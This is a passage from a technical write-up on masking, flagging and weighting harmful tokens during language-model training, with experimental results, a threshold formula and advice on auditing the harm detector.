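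$$\frac{L_{\text{corrupted}} - L_{\text{masked}}}{L_{\text{corrupted}} - L_{\text{clean}}},$$

where each $L$ is a model's loss on clean text. A mask that undid all the damage would score 100%. The result was −13% for GPT-2 and −0.3% for SmolLM2, so masking recovered nothing and made GPT-2 slightly worse. The models still read the wrong tokens when predicting later ones. Masking also removed about a tenth of the prediction targets, which might explain the small loss for GPT-2.

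Flagging wrong tokens in the input worked better. Yuan and colleagues kept the ordinary loss on every token but added a learned vector to each wrong token's input, so that later predictions could take its unreliability into account. This undid 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2. Flags at random positions undid none of it, so the benefit depended on which tokens were flagged.

Masking worked much better in the entity experiments. When Merdjanovska and colleagues masked every wrong label, their classifiers scored almost as well as classifiers trained on clean labels. The difference makes sense because a wrong entity label is only a training target. The classifier's input is the original text, which is correct and contains no labels.

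In Yuan and colleagues' corrupted text, the wrong words didn't fit what came after them, so a model that relied on them learned false connections. Harmful text such as an insult usually does fit what follows, so reading it helps the model predict the reply. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues varied whether the replacements fit the following text. Replacements that were more plausible given the preceding text did more damage as context, but only when they didn't fit what came next.

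The goals also differ. Yuan and colleagues wanted to restore a model's predictions on clean text, whereas a developer who masks insults wants a model that doesn't write them. The −13% therefore doesn't show that masks fail on toxic text. In SLUNG, masking kept toxic output well below the level seen with ordinary training.

Leaving masked tokens in the context is more of a drawback for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford point out that a model can develop useful internal representations of tokens it is never trained to predict. If an ordinary word follows a masked drug name, the model can lower its loss by learning something about the drug. This may be one reason their masked models relearned medicine with less text than the models trained with removal.

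A flag could tell the model that some context is harmful, but the model would still train on writing each insult, because the flag in Yuan and colleagues' method affects only later predictions. A developer would need to combine the flag with a mask, which Yuan and colleagues didn't test. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a related design that puts a made-up marker token in the training text. Masking the loss on the marker, so that the model read it but never learned to write it, gave a markedly safer model than training on the marker normally. The reason is still unclear.

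### Choosing a remedy

A lower threshold reduces misses at the cost of more false alarms. If scores are accurate probabilities of harm, and training on a harmful token is $c$ times as bad as losing a harmless one, the developer should mask a token when $cs > 1 - s$, or

$$s > \frac{1}{1 + c}.$$

If missing a harmful token is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold is 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1. A low threshold suits dangerous knowledge, because a few missed passages may be enough for the model to learn it, and Rathi and Radford's results with aggressive filtering support a low threshold for large models. It suits unlikelihood training much less. The formula also gives every harmless token the same value, but losing the last few occurrences of a group's name is worse than losing a few of the many occurrences of "the".

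Graded weights don't reduce the total error. If tokens have an accurate score of 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 trains on all of them, and the only error is training on the 10% that are harmful. A weight of $1 - s$ keeps 90% of the training on those harmful tokens and loses 10% of the training on the harmless ones, for a total error of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. For an accurate score $s$, the total error is $2s(1 - s)$, which is never smaller than the threshold's error. The advantage of graded weights is that they spread the error across more tokens. If a detector always gives "refugees" a score of 0.6, a mask removes every occurrence, while graded weights leave 40% of the training on each. If the word's true share is 0.20, the model would give it a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.

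A developer can also mask the tokens that the detector is unsure about, while training normally on clearly harmless tokens and applying unlikelihood only to clearly harmful ones. Wang and colleagues didn't try this combination in their toxicity experiment, where the unlikelihood version trained normally on uncertain sentences. Masking those sentences would have avoided both teaching the model to write them and penalizing the harmless ones among them.

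Merdjanovska and colleagues tested a version of this idea for training the classifier that produces the scores. They left a token out of the loss when the classifier disagreed with its label and had low confidence in its own prediction. The table gives average F1 scores on clean test data for one of their two models:

| Tokens left out of the loss | BC5CDR | NoiseBench | OntoNotes | Wikigold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
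| None | 69.6 | 73.7 | 58.7 | 62.2 |
| All uncertain tokens, one threshold | 64.4 | 73.6 | 56.9 | 62.4 |
| Uncertain tokens labeled "not an entity" | 70.7 | 73.5 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Uncertain tokens labeled as entities | 68.8 | 75.7 | 56.6 | 63.2 |
| Both groups, separate thresholds | 67.2 | 73.1 | 56.7 | 62.1 |

Using one threshold for all uncertain tokens was usually worse than doing nothing. Most tokens aren't part of an entity, so a shared threshold handles entity and non-entity tokens badly. Toxicity datasets have a similar imbalance, since most of their tokens are harmless. Leaving out uncertain tokens from one group helped when that group matched the most common kind of error, but the gains were small. Leaving them out of both groups removed too much of the training signal. The developer needs some clean labels to find out which kind of error is most common.

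An audit of the corpus to be filtered can provide those labels, though misses are hard to find. In the example with 100 harmful tokens per million, only about one unflagged token in 50,000 is harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Reviewers would find more misses by reading tokens that score just below the threshold and passages that a different kind of detector flags. To get an unbiased estimate of recall, they would also need to sample the remaining text and weight the samples correctly.

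The audit should also count errors by word. For each common word, a program can calculate the share of occurrences that the detector flags, and a person can review the words with high shares. A developer wants a high share for "idiot" but not for "refugees" or "islamic". This check needs no labeled text, and it finds false alarms concentrated on particular words, which an overall precision figure would not show. The developer should repeat it after any update to the classifier.

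Reviewers will sometimes disagree with the labels they use for comparison. When Schouten and colleagues examined samples of apparent detector errors, they considered the human label doubtful in 41% of the HateXplain cases and 24% of the SemEval cases. A developer who counted all of these as detector mistakes would underestimate the detector's accuracy and might retrain it to reproduce the annotators' errors. It would be better for two people to review each disputed flag against a written definition of what the model shouldn't learn.
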